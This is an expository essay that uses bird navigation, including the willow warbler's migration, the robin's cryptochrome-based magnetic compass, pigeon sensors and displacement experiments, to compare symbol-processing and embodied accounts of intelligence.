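# Bird navigation and what intelligence is: embodied skill versus abstract problem-solving

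## Two accounts of intelligence, and why a migrating bird tests them

Bird navigation is the ability of birds to find their way to places they cannot see, from a nest over the next hill to wintering grounds on another continent. Biologists study it mainly as a question about senses and behaviour. It is also a difficult case for theories of intelligence, because a migrating bird reaches a goal thousands of kilometres away, yet hardly anyone thinks it is cleverer than a human. Two accounts of intelligence lead to different views of the bird's ability. In the first, intelligence is general problem-solving, a kind of information processing that could run in a brain, a computer or anything else with the right organisation. In the second, it is skilled action by a body in its surroundings.

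The willow warbler, a songbird that weighs less than ten grams, shows how far a small bird can navigate. In *Ten grams and 13,000 km on the wing*, Sokolovskis, Bianco and colleagues (2018) tracked three males from the far northeast of Russia with geolocators, tiny loggers that record daylight, from which researchers can later work out a bird's position. All three left between 17 and 21 August 2016 and headed west across Russia. They stopped for about two weeks, probably in southwestern Asia, though the location is uncertain because day length doesn't indicate latitude around the equinox. They then turned south, and by mid-December they were in southern Tanzania or northern Mozambique, more than 13,000 km from where they had bred. Most songbirds make such journeys alone. A person without instruments, charts or training would be very unlikely to complete the same journey.

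Explanations of this usually start from a distinction that Gustav Kramer drew more than sixty years ago for homing pigeons. *Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going* (Chernetsov and Utvenko, 2025) explains that an animal heading somewhere beyond the range of its senses needs both a map, which is the ability to work out its position relative to the goal, and a compass, which is the ability to choose a direction and hold it. The compass relies on the sun, the stars or the Earth's magnetic field, which many birds can sense (magnetoreception). *Map and compass navigation* (Morford, Wynn and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as successive steps, in which the map gives the direction of the goal and the compass keeps the animal pointing that way. A hiker with only a compass can walk due south all day without knowing whether the goal is in that direction.

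Young birds on their first migration may be in roughly the hiker's position. On the standard account, they inherit a "clock-and-compass" programme, which has them fly in one direction for a set number of days, then in another for a set number more, and then stop. Hand-reared garden warblers in circular test arenas changed direction in the same sequence as their wild relatives. Chernetsov and Utvenko think many first-time migrants also have some inborn means of checking where they are. So it isn't obvious how much of the feat depends on the birds knowing where they are rather than following the programme.

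### Three answers to the puzzle

One answer is that the warbler is intelligent and the usual scale is wrong. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, give some reason to distrust the scale: intelligence testing developed around written answers to set questions, a format that suits literate humans. They also deny that human intelligence differs in kind from that of many other animals. They attribute symphonies and scientific theories to language, invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, and they find all of these except complex language in other species, at least to a degree.

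The same authors nonetheless refuse to extend the compliment to navigation. A pigeon may home from more than 100 km away, but they would no more call it intelligent for this than they would call a person intelligent for learning to walk or ride a bicycle. These are default competences that evolution has given to most members of a species. This is the deflationary answer: the bird has a good sense and an inherited routine, and intelligence is something else. Sokolovskis and colleagues' results lend it some support. When they simulated routes, no single compass rule reproduced the warblers' path without modification, but a sun compass or a magnetic one came close if the birds switched course once along the way. Thirteen thousand kilometres might come down to two rules in sequence. (The birds were adults, though, and could have been using other cues as well.)

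Still, the reason Pothos and Widdows give for excluding homing, that it is a default competence of nearly every member of the species, would also exclude language, which they put at the centre of human intelligence. A better reason would be that the bird's routine is rigid and would carry on even if the circumstances changed, which experimenters can check.

Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, describe a device that comes close to isolating the sense half of the deflationary answer. The feelSpace belt has thirty small motors around the waist, and only the one facing north vibrates. After six weeks of daily wear, people learned the directions and layout of a virtual-reality environment more accurately than people who had never worn the belt. In another group, eight of nine wearers reported acquiring a new spatial sense. It would be odd to say that the belt had made any of them more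 intelligent. But the vibration only indicates north, so the better grasp of layout had to come from what the wearers did with that information. A new sense therefore changes what an animal can learn without itself amounting to intelligence.

The remaining answer is that "intelligence" names no single thing, so asking whether the bird or the human has more of it is like asking whether a sprinter is fitter than a weightlifter. Psychologists have argued over a version of this for more than a century. Charles Spearman proposed a general factor behind people's scores on different tests, Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities, and Howard Gardner later listed separate musical, spatial, linguistic and interpersonal intelligences, among others. Pothos and Widdows note that the general and specific factors can fit together in a hierarchy. This debate is hard to apply to birds because intelligence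 researchers wanted to explain why some people score higher on tests than others. A factor that explains differences among humans may not be something that humans and warblers have in different amounts.

### Intelligence as symbol manipulation

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped to found AI research, gave the classic statement of the information-processing account in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the published version of their Turing Award lecture. They begin by defining a physical symbol system. It contains symbols (physical patterns) and expressions (structures of symbols). It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions, so it produces a collection of expressions that changes over time.

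Two further notions make this more than the shuffling of tokens. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. A delivery robot's stored entry for the kitchen designates the kitchen if the entry affects where the robot goes in the right way. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out, as a computer does when it runs a program. The system must also meet some demanding conditions. A symbol may designate any expression, the system can build and alter expressions in arbitrary ways, and it has essentially unlimited room for them.

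The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system could, with further organisation, show general intelligence. Newell and Simon use "general" to mean the scope of human action. In any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. This is close to what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions differ, but AGI usually means AI with human-level competence across most cognitive tasks.

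This account leaves the body out of intelligence because nothing in the definition depends on what the patterns are made of. They could be made of transistors or neurons, and Newell and Simon include realisation "by multiple technologies" in the concept itself. A body supplies inputs and carries out outputs. *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme* (Shapiro, 2007) illustrates the view with a hypothetical psychologist who feeds an animal's nervous system, in a laboratory, exactly the sensory code it would have received while roaming a jungle. On the traditional view, the animal's thinking would be the same in both places. If the animal were a warbler, its wings and the wind would matter to its cognition only through the signals reaching its nervous system.

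Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. Their evidence was a growing number of programs that played chess and solved puzzles, the success of symbol-based models of human reasoning, and the lack of an equally precise rival theory. According to Shapiro, critics replied that these successes came from tasks that lend themselves to step-by-step description, and that robots built on the same principles had great difficulty crossing a cluttered room, which a cockroach can do. Connectionist networks posed a different challenge. They compute by passing activation through weighted connections and have no obvious symbols or explicit rules. If such a network achieved general intelligence, symbols in Newell and Simon's sense might not be necessary, but the body would still be incidental.

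A bird could not refute the hypothesis just by navigating well. The hypothesis holds that symbols are necessary only for *general* intelligence, so a warbler that crossed continents without using any would not be a counterexample. But Newell and Simon also remark that we measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite the variations, difficulties and complexities of its environment. By that measure, an animal that reaches Mozambique through headwinds and storms shows some intelligence. The two standards are easy to reconcile for humans, but the warbler meets the second without meeting the first.

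### Embodied cognition and its three theses

Embodied cognition is more a research programme than a theory, and its researchers disagree about a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* follows Shapiro in organising the programme around three theses.

*Conceptualization* is the thesis that an organism's body limits which concepts it can acquire. The standard example is "up", which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argue humans have because they stand upright and because nearly everything they do changes or maintains that posture. People then extend the concept to other things, such as mood, when they say that somebody's spirits rise or sink. Lakoff and Johnson suggest that a spherical creature living without gravity would have no use for "up" and so would think differently about happiness. This part of the case is speculative, since no such creature is known.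 Experiments provide better evidence. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people whether sentences such as "open the drawer" made sense, and had them answer by moving a hand to a button. People answered faster when the hand moved in the direction that the sentence implied. Critics reply that the movement may only be associated with the concept, much as thinking of a lemon can make the mouth water even though this reaction is not part of what "lemon" means.

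*Replacement* is the more radical thesis that cognitive science should give up symbols, representations and inference in favour of other tools, often the mathematics of systems that change continuously. In the standard example, people wag both index fingers side to side like windscreen wipers and speed up. At some point the fingers flip involuntarily into a mirror-image pattern, moving towards and away from each other. The reverse doesn't happen. A single differential equation captures this, with nothing in it that stands for a plan or an instruction. In the equation, both patterns are stable at low speeds, but only the mirror-image one is stable above a critical speed. The model also predicts erratic fluctuations just before the flip, which observers find.

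The obvious worry is whether finger-wagging is cognition at all, and whether anything similar would work for harder tasks. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call some tasks "representation-hungry", such as thinking about unicorns, which are never around to be responded to. Mohan Matthen's example sits closer to navigation. Suppose an animal knows the way from A to B and the way from A to C, and from these works out how to get from B to C, a route it has never taken. It is hard to see how it could do that without some internal record of how the three places lie. (Researchers call such a record a cognitive map.)

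*Constitution* is the thesis that the body, and perhaps parts of the world, are literally parts of the cognitive system, not just outside influences on it. Baking powder is part of a scone in a way that the hot oven isn't, though both make it rise. When someone multiplies two large numbers on paper, some steps of the calculation take place on the page, and Robert Wilson argues that the pencil and paper are then part of the system doing the sum. A sceptic can say that they are tools, like an axe, and that calling them parts of the mind adds nothing. Shapiro has a more interesting objection. Wilson's argument depends on the calculation being the same process whether its steps take place in neurons or on paper. But if the hardware makes no difference, then bodies as such don't matter either, and the programme was supposed to show that they do.

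Of the three, only replacement denies that cognition needs representations, internal states that stand for something in the world and guide behaviour when that thing can't be sensed. Even replacement has milder versions that give up rule-guided inference but keep representation. Conceptualization concerns where the content of concepts comes from, so it is compatible with representations. So is constitution, since the sum on the page consists of written symbols that someone reads and understands. Newen and Gallagher draw a similar distinction. They call a capacity *weakly* embodied if it relies on the brain's sensory and motor areas, as when the word "kick" activates the area for the foot, and *strongly* embodied if it relies on the body beyond the brain.

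### Body, representation and generality

All this suggests separating three questions that arguments about intelligence tend to merge: whether a capacity depends on a particular sort of body, whether it uses representations, and whether it is general, meaning that it carries over to new problems of quite different kinds. Answering yes to one settles very little about the others. A chess program uses representations, but it needs no particular body and can only play chess. Wagging one's fingers in time requires a body but, if the replacement theorists are right, no representations.

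Hearing shows how a capacity can be both embodied and computational. Shapiro points out that the distance between an animal's ears affects how sharply it hears. The auditory system uses that distance but doesn't need to represent it, because the ears are already that far apart. The brain may still do plenty of computation, but the same processing in a wider head would put sounds in the wrong place.

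A bird's map could well be another such case. *The discovery of the use of magnetic navigational information* describes the map as a mental representation that birds build from experience. They learn how factors such as the strength and tilt of the magnetic field change across their home region, then extrapolate beyond it. If that is right, adult navigation is an embodied skill that depends on the bird's senses, body and surroundings, but it also uses representations. The bird still seems to lack generality, since we wouldn't expect its map to help with an unrelated problem such as opening a box. A more defensible version of the deflationary answer is therefore that the warbler falls short of intelligence because its competence is narrow, however much thinking its navigation involves.

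In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that generality doesn't need a body. They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that a purely digital agent could meet all these criteria if it had grounding, a connection between its symbols and the things they are about, and that consistent feedback from an online environment would be enough to provide it. They accept that such an agent might be said to lack physical intuition, but reply that intelligence doesn't require it. They also concede that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. Their own conclusion depends largely on their definition, which someone who thinks skilled movement is central to intelligence would reject because it leaves movement out.

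## The European robin's magnetic compass

According to the deflationary answer, the warbler's journey depends largely on a sense that humans lack. To judge that answer, we need to know what the sense provides and what the bird still has to work out for itself. The best-studied case is the European robin, a songbird that migrates at night. Researchers have been testing its magnetic compass for about sixty years and can now describe a candidate sensor down to the movements of single electrons, but they haven't yet shown that a living robin uses it.

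### Turning the field around a caged bird

In spring and autumn, a caged robin becomes restless at night and hops towards the side of the cage that faces its migratory direction. When German researchers turned the magnetic field around caged robins in the 1960s, the birds turned with it, according to *Roodborstje ziet het magnetisch veld*, a Dutch news report from Welingelichte Kringen.

The usual apparatus is now a funnel, which Stephen and John Emlen introduced in 1966. The bird stands at the bottom and leaves marks on the paper lining each time it hops up the sloping wall. Large wire coils around the funnel carry a current that adds to the Earth's field, so an experimenter can rotate magnetic north by, say, 120 degrees without changing the field's strength. One bird's marks on one night are noisy, so researchers test many birds, often repeatedly, and check whether the average directions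 cluster more than expected by chance and whether the cluster moves with the field.

In *Magnetic Compass of European Robins* (1972), Wolfgang and Roswitha Wiltschko used coils to test whether robins find north from the magnetic field's polarity or its slope. A compass needle responds to polarity, the direction in which the field runs along its lines. In the northern hemisphere, the field lines also dip into the ground towards the north, so an animal could find north from this slope (the inclination) without detecting polarity. An experimenter can separate the two possibilities by reversing the horizontal part of the field, the vertical part, or both.

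| Field around the bird | "North" for a compass needle | "North" for an inclination compass |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | North | North |
| Horizontal part reversed | South | South |
| Vertical part reversed | North | South |
| Both parts reversed | South | North |
| Horizontal field, no slope | North | None |

Robins match the last column of the table. The Wiltschkos concluded that a robin takes as north the direction in which the field line and the pull of gravity form the smaller angle. Strictly, this tells the bird which way the pole is and which way the equator is. The willow warblers that flew from Russia to southeastern Africa would have crossed the magnetic equator, where the field lines are level. Beyond it, the same southward course would have led towards the pole instead of the equator. If the warblers were relying on an inclination compass, they had to change the rule or use something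 else for that part of the journey.

### Why such a weak field is hard to detect

The Earth's magnetic field, at about 50 microtesla, is too weak to break a chemical bond or keep a single molecule pointing north. The magnetic energy of one electron spin in that field is the Bohr magneton (9.3 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per tesla) multiplied by the field strength, or about 4.6 × 10⁻²⁸ joules. The thermal energy of randomly jostling molecules at a bird's body temperature is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, nearly ten million times greater.

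One way to sense a magnetic field as weak as Earth's is to combine the magnetism of many atoms, as a crystal of iron oxide does. Another is to use a chemical reaction that is already under way and could easily end in either of two ways, so that the field has to supply almost no energy. Klaus Schulten and colleagues proposed the second mechanism for birds in 1978, and in 2000 Schulten's group suggested that the reaction might happen in cryptochromes, a family of proteins that absorb blue light.

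Timing then becomes the main constraint. In a magnetic field an electron's spin precesses: its axis sweeps round like that of a tilted spinning top, at a rate proportional to the field. Gravell, Murton and colleagues (2025), in *Spectroscopic Characterization of Radical Pair Photochemistry in Nonmigratory Avian Cryptochromes*, give a rate of 700 MHz for a field of 25 millitesla. The Earth's field is 500 times weaker, so the rate is about 1.4 MHz, or one turn every 700 nanoseconds. If the reaction ends much sooner than that, the field has no time to affect it. The spins must also stay correlated for about as long, despite the movement in the surrounding protein.

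### The radical-pair mechanism, step by step

Most researchers now favour cryptochrome 4a (Cry4a), a protein that robins make in the light-sensitive cells of the retina, as the magnetic sensor. It contains FAD, a flavin pigment that absorbs blue light. Kumar, Timmer and colleagues (2026) found in *Coherent Vibrational Wave Packet Motion in ErCry4a Proteins Monitors the Redox State* that within about 360 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) after the flavin absorbs light, an electron jumps to it from the nearest tryptophan, an amino acid in the protein.

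The first tryptophan is now missing an electron. It takes one from a second tryptophan, which takes one from a third, and the gap moves outwards along a chain of four. According to Luo, Hungerland and colleagues (2025), in *Protein and Solvent Reorganization Drives Radical Pair Stability in Avian Cryptochrome 4a*, the second and third jumps take about 30 and 140 picoseconds. Both are faster than the competing reaction, in which the electron on the flavin returns and the process ends. The jumps leave a pair of radicals, molecules with an unpaired electron, one at the flavin and the other near the protein's surface. Gravell and colleagues measured a separation of 2.1 nanometres in the chicken's version of the protein. The distance matters because two spins that are too close affect each other so strongly that a weak outside field makes no difference.

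The two unpaired electrons begin with their spins opposed, which is called a singlet state. In a triplet state, the spins are roughly parallel. Many of the hydrogen and nitrogen nuclei around the electrons are tiny magnets, and because each electron has different nuclei near it, the two spins drift out of step. The pair therefore alternates between singlet and triplet. An outside magnetic field alters this alternation, which changes how likely the pair is to be in each state when it reacts.

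The pair's state determines which reactions are possible. Only a singlet pair can recombine directly, which returns the electron and restores the protein to its original form. Pairs of either kind can instead lose a proton from the tryptophan, which prevents the electron from going straight back and leads to a much longer-lived form of the flavin. The balance of singlets and triplets therefore affects how much of this long-lived form accumulates.

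The mechanism gets around the energy problem because light drives the chemistry. A photon of blue light supplies roughly a billion times the magnetic energy of the spin. The field only influences the reaction's outcome, much as a small force on railway points can send a heavy train down a different track.

For the reaction to work as a compass, its yield must also depend on the field's direction. It can, because the magnetic influence of the nuclei is stronger along some axes of the molecule than along others. If many cryptochromes are lined up in the retina, the yield will vary with the angle between them and the field line. Reversing the field leaves the yield unchanged, so such a sensor would not detect polarity, and robins don't detect it either.

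The last step is the least certain. The flavin's new state probably changes the protein's shape, which would let the protein act on other molecules in the cell. *What Computational Simulations Tell Us about Cryptochromes in Magnetoreception* (Cascone, Cupellini and Mennucci, 2026) lists six candidate partners. One is part of a protein that relays light signals in cone cells, and later experiments confirmed that it binds to Cry4a. A robin might therefore see the field as a faint pattern of light and shade over its ordinary view, but this is a guess.

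### Radio waves and a region of the forebrain

If radical pairs are the sensor, a weak field that oscillates millions of times a second could disrupt them by driving their electron spins at their resonant frequencies. The same field should hardly affect a compass made of iron crystals. Thorsten Ritz and colleagues tested this in *Resonance Effects Indicate a Radical-Pair Mechanism for Avian Magnetic Compass* (2004) by exposing robins in test cages to an added 7 MHz field of about 0.47 microtesla, roughly one per cent of the strength of the Earth's. When the added field was parallel to the Earth's, the birds headed in their normal seasonal direction. When it was tilted by 24 or 48 degrees, they were disoriented. A vertical field spanning 0.1 to 10 MHz also disoriented them. The comparison between angles is the best part of the design because the frequency and strength stayed the same, which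 makes it hard to attribute the disorientation to a general effect of the equipment.

Svenja Engels and colleagues found a similar effect by accident and reported it in *Anthropogenic Electromagnetic Noise Disrupts Magnetic Compass Orientation in a Migratory Bird* (2014). Robins in wooden huts on the University of Oldenburg's campus couldn't orient by the magnetic field. The researchers lined the huts with grounded aluminium, which cut electromagnetic noise between 50 kHz and 5 MHz to about a hundredth, and the birds could orient again. They lost this ability when the researchers disconnected the grounding or generated noise inside the screened huts. Away from the city, robins could orient without screening. The tests were double-blind, which matters in a research area with a long record of claims that failed to replicate.

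These results support the radical-pair explanation, but the fields seem too weak to have much effect on a short-lived pair. By the same proportion as before, a field of 0.47 microtesla would need at least 75 microseconds to turn an electron's spin once, so in a pair that lasted one microsecond it would turn the spin by about five degrees at most. The Oldenburg noise was weaker still. Either the pairs in a living robin stay correlated for much longer than a microsecond, or the explanation is incomplete.

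Other evidence comes from Cluster N, a patch of the forebrain that processes visual information and becomes active at night in migrating songbirds. Manuela Zapka and colleagues studied 36 robins, according to the International Business Times, and published the results in *Visual but Not Trigeminal Mediation of Magnetic Compass Information in a Migratory Bird* (2009). After the researchers destroyed Cluster N on both sides of the brain in some robins, the birds could no longer orient by the magnetic field, but they could still use the sun and the stars. In other robins, the researchers cut the nerve that carries signals from the upper beak, where some biologists thought there was an iron-based sensor, and the magnetic compass still worked.

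The lesioned birds could still orient by the sun and stars, so the operation had not left them too ill or too confused to migrate. The result therefore shows that a robin's magnetic compass needs a visual part of the brain, but it does not identify the molecule that detects the field.

### What laboratories have learned about cryptochrome 4a

Cry4a became the leading candidate for the magnetic sensor partly because two of the birds' other cryptochromes, Cry1 and Cry2, don't seem to hold on to FAD, without which the radical pair can't form. Majewska, Hanić and colleagues (2025), in *European Robin Cryptochrome-4a Associates with Lipid Bilayers in an Ordered Manner*, add that robins produce more Cry4a in the migratory season, and that the protein varies a good deal between groups of birds, as sensory proteins often do.

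Jingjing Xu and colleagues carried out the key test in *Magnetic Sensitivity of Cryptochrome 4 from a Migratory Songbird* (2021). They had bacteria make the robin's protein, purified it, lit it with blue light and measured how a magnetic field changed how much light the radicals absorbed. They did the same with the versions from chickens and pigeons, neither of which migrates. All three formed radical pairs and responded to magnetic fields, and the robin's seemed to respond most. The robin's protein was the first magnetically sensitive molecule identified from the eye of a migratory bird. But the comparison between species used a field of 10 millitesla, about 200 times the Earth's, and the proteins were in solution rather than in a retina. Henrik Mouritsen, whose group at Oldenburg led the work, says that nobody has yet shown that this happens in birds' eyes.

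Migratory birds may have evolved a more magnetically sensitive protein, and Gravell and colleagues tested this idea with the chicken's version. An earlier survey of 363 bird genomes had identified two positions, both next to the outer end of the tryptophan chain, where natural selection seemed to have favoured particular amino acids in migratory songbirds. The team changed the amino acid at each position in the chicken protein to match the robin's. Neither change detectably altered the protein's magnetic sensitivity. The team concluded that if the two birds' proteins differ in a way that matters for navigation, the difference probably lies in how the proteins pass the signal on.

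Another of their mutations had a much larger effect. Disabling the fourth tryptophan, which left a chain of three, made the response to a 30-millitesla field about four times as large. Xu's team had seen an increase in the robin protein as well. This is odd if the chain evolved as a magnetic sensor, because removing a part ought not to improve it. One proposal is that the third and fourth tryptophans do different jobs and the pair switches rapidly between them. The closer arrangement would be sensitive to the field, and the more distant one would last long enough to start a signal. Luo and colleagues calculated that the two arrangements are almost equal in energy, which supports this proposal. Cascone and colleagues point out that the answer depends heavily on which model of the protein's structure a simulation starts from. The measurements that might settle the question were made at 80 kelvin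 (about −193 °C), where the balance could be quite different.

Majewska and colleagues tested whether the molecules could line up, as a compass would require. They built an artificial membrane from fats like those in the retina's cone cells and let the robin protein attach to it. Infrared measurements indicated that the attached molecules shared a partly restricted orientation instead of pointing in every direction. However, an artificial membrane on a gold surface is quite different from a robin's eye.

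The most serious problem is sensitivity. Simple models, in which each electron interacts with only one or two nuclei, predict that the Earth's field could have a useful effect. But real radicals have many magnetic nuclei, and the protein around them is constantly moving. Cascone and colleagues report that simulations including these features predict only a very small effect at the Earth's field strength. They consider the spin step the least established part of the mechanism. They also describe fruit fly experiments in which a fragment of cryptochrome without the tryptophan chain still supported responses to magnetic fields, so the standard account of where the radical pair forms may be incomplete.

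Settling this will take experiments as well as better simulations. The most direct causal test would be to disable the Cry4a gene in a migratory songbird and test its orientation in a funnel. If Cry4a is the sensor, the bird should lose its magnetic compass but keep its ordinary vision and its star compass. Researchers could also record from cells in the retina while rotating a magnetic field as strong as the Earth's, to see whether the cells' activity follows the field's direction and stops without blue light. The Transmitter's *Finally, a new route for the magnetic-sense field* (2026) reports that new data from monarch butterflies could also help end the dispute.

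### Rival sensors in the pigeon's ear and liver

Pigeons have provided evidence for two quite different sensors. Gregory Nordmann and colleagues, in *A Global Screen for Magnetically Induced Neuronal Activity in the Pigeon Brain* (2025), exposed pigeons to magnetic stimuli and searched the whole brain for recently active neurons. They found activity in a region that receives signals from the balance organs of the inner ear, and in a higher area of the forebrain. The activity didn't depend on light, so a light-driven cryptochrome is unlikely to have caused it.

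Their explanation is electromagnetic induction, the principle behind a dynamo. The balance organs contain loops of conductive fluid, so a small voltage should arise in them when a bird turns its head in a magnetic field. Nordmann's team found that some sensory cells there have the molecular equipment to detect weak voltages. This is good evidence that magnetic stimuli reach the pigeon's brain, and it suggests a route, but it doesn't show that pigeons navigate this way. Testing that would require disabling the candidate cells without impairing balance, then seeing whether the birds stop responding to a rotated field.

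Lisowski, Quetting and colleagues (2026) argue for a stranger candidate, the liver, in *Homing Pigeon Navigation Relies on Superparamagnetic Macrophages under Overcast Conditions*. Macrophages are immune cells that, among other things, digest old red blood cells and store the iron as tiny oxide particles. The cells are superparamagnetic, so they magnetise very readily in an outside field and lose the magnetism when the field is gone. According to the Max Planck Society's *Pigeons navigate using magnetic sensors in their livers*, the liver gave by far the strongest magnetic response of the organs the team examined, and electron microscopy showed the iron-rich cells lying close to nerve fibres.

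Simanaitis (2026), in *Pigeon Nav Part 2*, quotes the design of the behavioural test from the paper. The researchers trained 34 pigeons to fly home alone over a 19 km route. After ten successful flights each, 18 birds received a drug that kills macrophages and 16 controls received a harmless version. The next day, under complete cloud, every control bird was home within 70 minutes. The treated birds scattered in random directions, and none returned that day while the cloud lasted. Once the sun came out, they flew home normally.

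The difference is striking for a small experiment, but outside experts disagree about what it means. In Scientific American's *A new study says homing pigeon livers act like compasses*, the geobiologist Joe Kirschvink says he isn't convinced and that earlier attempts to base a magnetic sense on superparamagnetic particles reached a dead end. The form of iron in macrophages barely responds to a field as weak as the Earth's. Pascal Malkemper, who studies magnetoreception in mole rats, wonders whether the drug agitated the birds. Ritz, who led the radio-frequency tests on robins, is more receptive. In *How do pigeons sense Earth's magnetic field?* (Grandoni, 2026), he calls the mechanism plausible and puts himself in the "both can be true" camp.

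Biologists once believed that pigeons had iron-filled magnetic neurons in their beaks. In 2012, Science News' *Pigeon navigation finding called off-course* reported that David Keays and colleagues had found that most of these cells were macrophages, not neurons. That finding undid the beak hypothesis. The liver hypothesis also involves macrophages, but gives them a sensory role.

The larger gap is that the homing test, as the paper describes it, varied the birds' macrophages and the weather but never the magnetic field. The treated birds' success in sunshine shows that they could fly and wanted to go home, but not that they had lost a magnetic sense. They might have been slightly unwell and able to manage only the easier task. A stronger test would put small coils on pigeons under cloud and reverse the field. If the hypothesis is right, untreated birds should change direction and treated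 birds should not. Cutting the nerves that serve the liver would be another test, since the magnetic signal has to reach the brain to guide the bird.

None of this counts much against the robin evidence. Majewska and colleagues doubt that pigeons have a light-dependent compass at all, partly because researchers have seen Cluster N become active only in songbirds that migrate at night. Robins and pigeons may have solved the same problem separately. Pigeons may also need a magnetic sense less than robins do. In *Distant Landmarks Used for Navigation by Homing Pigeons* (2026), pigeons released above fog homed precisely only when they could see distant landmarks.

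### From a reading to a course

If the radical-pair account is right, the robin gets a signal that varies with the angle between its head and the field line. The brain wouldn't have to calculate how the cryptochromes are oriented if the membranes of the retina already hold them in place, so the compass would depend on the body much as hearing does.

A pocket compass gives a person a better reading than the robin gets, because it works in the dark and tells north from south. The lack of a built-in compass explains why someone without instruments would soon wander off course on a cloudy night. It can't be the whole reason people don't migrate like robins, since people with compasses still need to know where to go.

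Plenty of processing remains after the sensor has done its part. If the signal arrives through the eye, the brain has to separate it from ordinary differences in brightness, which change whenever the bird moves its head. It has to combine the slope of the field with the direction of gravity, or the robin couldn't tell the poleward end of the line from the other. Above all, the bird has to choose a heading. A robin in the same cage and the same field hops roughly northwards in spring and southwards in autumn, so the direction comes from something inside the bird, such as its seasonal state and an inherited or learned preference. (Whether it also has a magnetic map is a separate question, for which researchers have to move birds off their route.)

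In Zapka's lesion experiments, robins that had lost the magnetic compass still headed the right way when they could see the sun or the stars, so they had not lost their migratory direction along with the compass. The simplest explanation is that a robin stores a single heading that it can follow using different compasses, which would be a representation, though a limited one. It may instead have a separate rule for each compass, one for the stars and one for the magnetic field. The lesion results fit both explanations. An experimenter could try to distinguish them by teaching a bird a new heading with only one compass available, then testing it with only the other.

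## Migrating birds moved off course

A caged robin that hops towards the south-west may have inherited that heading, or it may know that its wintering grounds lie to the south-west. Its scratches on the funnel would look the same either way. To find out which, researchers catch a bird on migration, carry it far to one side of its route and let it go. A bird with only a heading will fly parallel to its old route and miss the goal by roughly the distance the researchers carried it, while a bird that also has a map will turn towards the goal.

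Biologists call the second ability true navigation, which means finding a goal from an unfamiliar place using only the cues available there. The definition excludes familiar landmarks and cues coming from the goal itself. It also excludes information from the outward journey, since an animal that kept track of its turns and distances could get back without a map.

### Starlings and sparrows

*Two Types of Orientation in Migrating Starlings* (Perdeck, 1958) describes the classic experiment. Between 1948 and 1957, Perdeck's team caught 11,247 starlings on autumn migration near The Hague, ringed them and flew them to Basel, Zürich or Geneva, about 600 km to the south-southeast. About two thirds of the birds were in their first autumn and had never seen their wintering grounds in north-western France and southern England.

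Perdeck traced the birds through rings that people later found and reported. The adults turned north-west and reached their usual wintering grounds. The young birds kept flying south-west, as they would have done from the Netherlands, and spent the winter in southern France and Spain. They did so whether he had released them with adults or separately.

Age itself may not explain the difference between the two groups. In a later experiment, Perdeck moved about 3,400 young starlings in February and March, shortly before their first flight back to breed. These birds corrected their course just as adults did. They were still less than a year old, but they were returning to a region where they had already lived.

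Starlings travel in flocks, so the young birds could have copied their direction from others, either by joining Swiss flocks after release or by flying with adults in the Netherlands before capture. A Dutch and Swiss team re-examined Perdeck's records and added new data to test the first possibility. According to the Netherlands Institute of Ecology's *Migrating starlings are no copycats*, the result settles the debate. Chernetsov and Utvenko agree that following local flocks can't explain where the young birds went. The second possibility is harder to exclude, because the starlings had already been migrating for some time when Perdeck caught them.

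In *Evidence for a Navigational Map Stretching Across the Continental US in a Migratory Songbird* (2007), Kasper Thorup and colleagues moved birds much further and tracked them directly. According to Aves Biology's *Avian Navigation and Orientation*, they took 15 adult and 15 juvenile white-crowned sparrows 3,700 km from Washington State to Princeton, New Jersey, then followed the birds' radio transmitters from small aircraft. Eight adults that got more than 25 km from the release site had flown west-southwest on average (252°), roughly towards their wintering grounds. Nine juveniles had flown slightly west of south (192°), close to their normal migratory direction. Headings within each group were very similar, scoring 0.93 for adults and 0.99 for juveniles on a scale from 0 (no shared direction) to 1 (identical headings).

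Princeton's own account, *For migrating sparrows, kids have a compass, but adults have the map* (2007), attributes the difference to experience, since the adults had already made a complete round trip. The sample is small, and the tracks show which way the sparrows turned but not whether they arrived. The starling recoveries provide the missing evidence about arrival, so the two experiments are stronger together.

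Experienced birds don't always correct for being moved, though. In an even earlier experiment, researchers moved 507 hooded crows 750 km west during spring migration, and neither the young birds nor the adults compensated. In *Experienced migratory songbirds do not display goal-ward orientation after release*, researchers caught white-throated sparrows beside Lake Erie and released them in Saskatchewan. The birds didn't head for the capture site or their breeding grounds. Species may differ, or some birds may need longer to work out where they are.

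Researchers also disagree about the juveniles. Rabøl (2023), in *Juvenile White-crowned Sparrows compensate for displacement from western to eastern US*, re-analysed Thorup's flights and concluded that the young birds had compensated too. The question is hard to settle partly because nobody can observe which way a displaced bird would have flown if it had not been moved. Researchers have to infer that heading from other birds, and their choice of baseline can affect whether a flight counts as a parallel course or a correction.

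### What a young bird inherits

Hand-raised birds provide better evidence than starlings that the first heading is inherited. Helbig (1991), in *Inheritance of migratory direction in a bird species*, studied blackcaps, small warblers that migrate south-west from western Germany and south-east from eastern Austria. In orientation cages, hand-raised birds from each population chose that population's direction. When Helbig crossed the two populations, the hybrids on average headed roughly south, between their parents' directions. They can't have copied this heading from either population, because neither uses it. In a later review, Helbig concluded that young migrants inherit a direction and an approximate distance but not the location of their winter quarters.

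In central Sweden, where willow warblers that migrate south-west meet others that migrate south-east, the hybrids take one of those two directions rather than an intermediate one. Chernetsov and Utvenko report that two genes largely determine which direction a hybrid takes, and that one gene suppresses the effect of the other.

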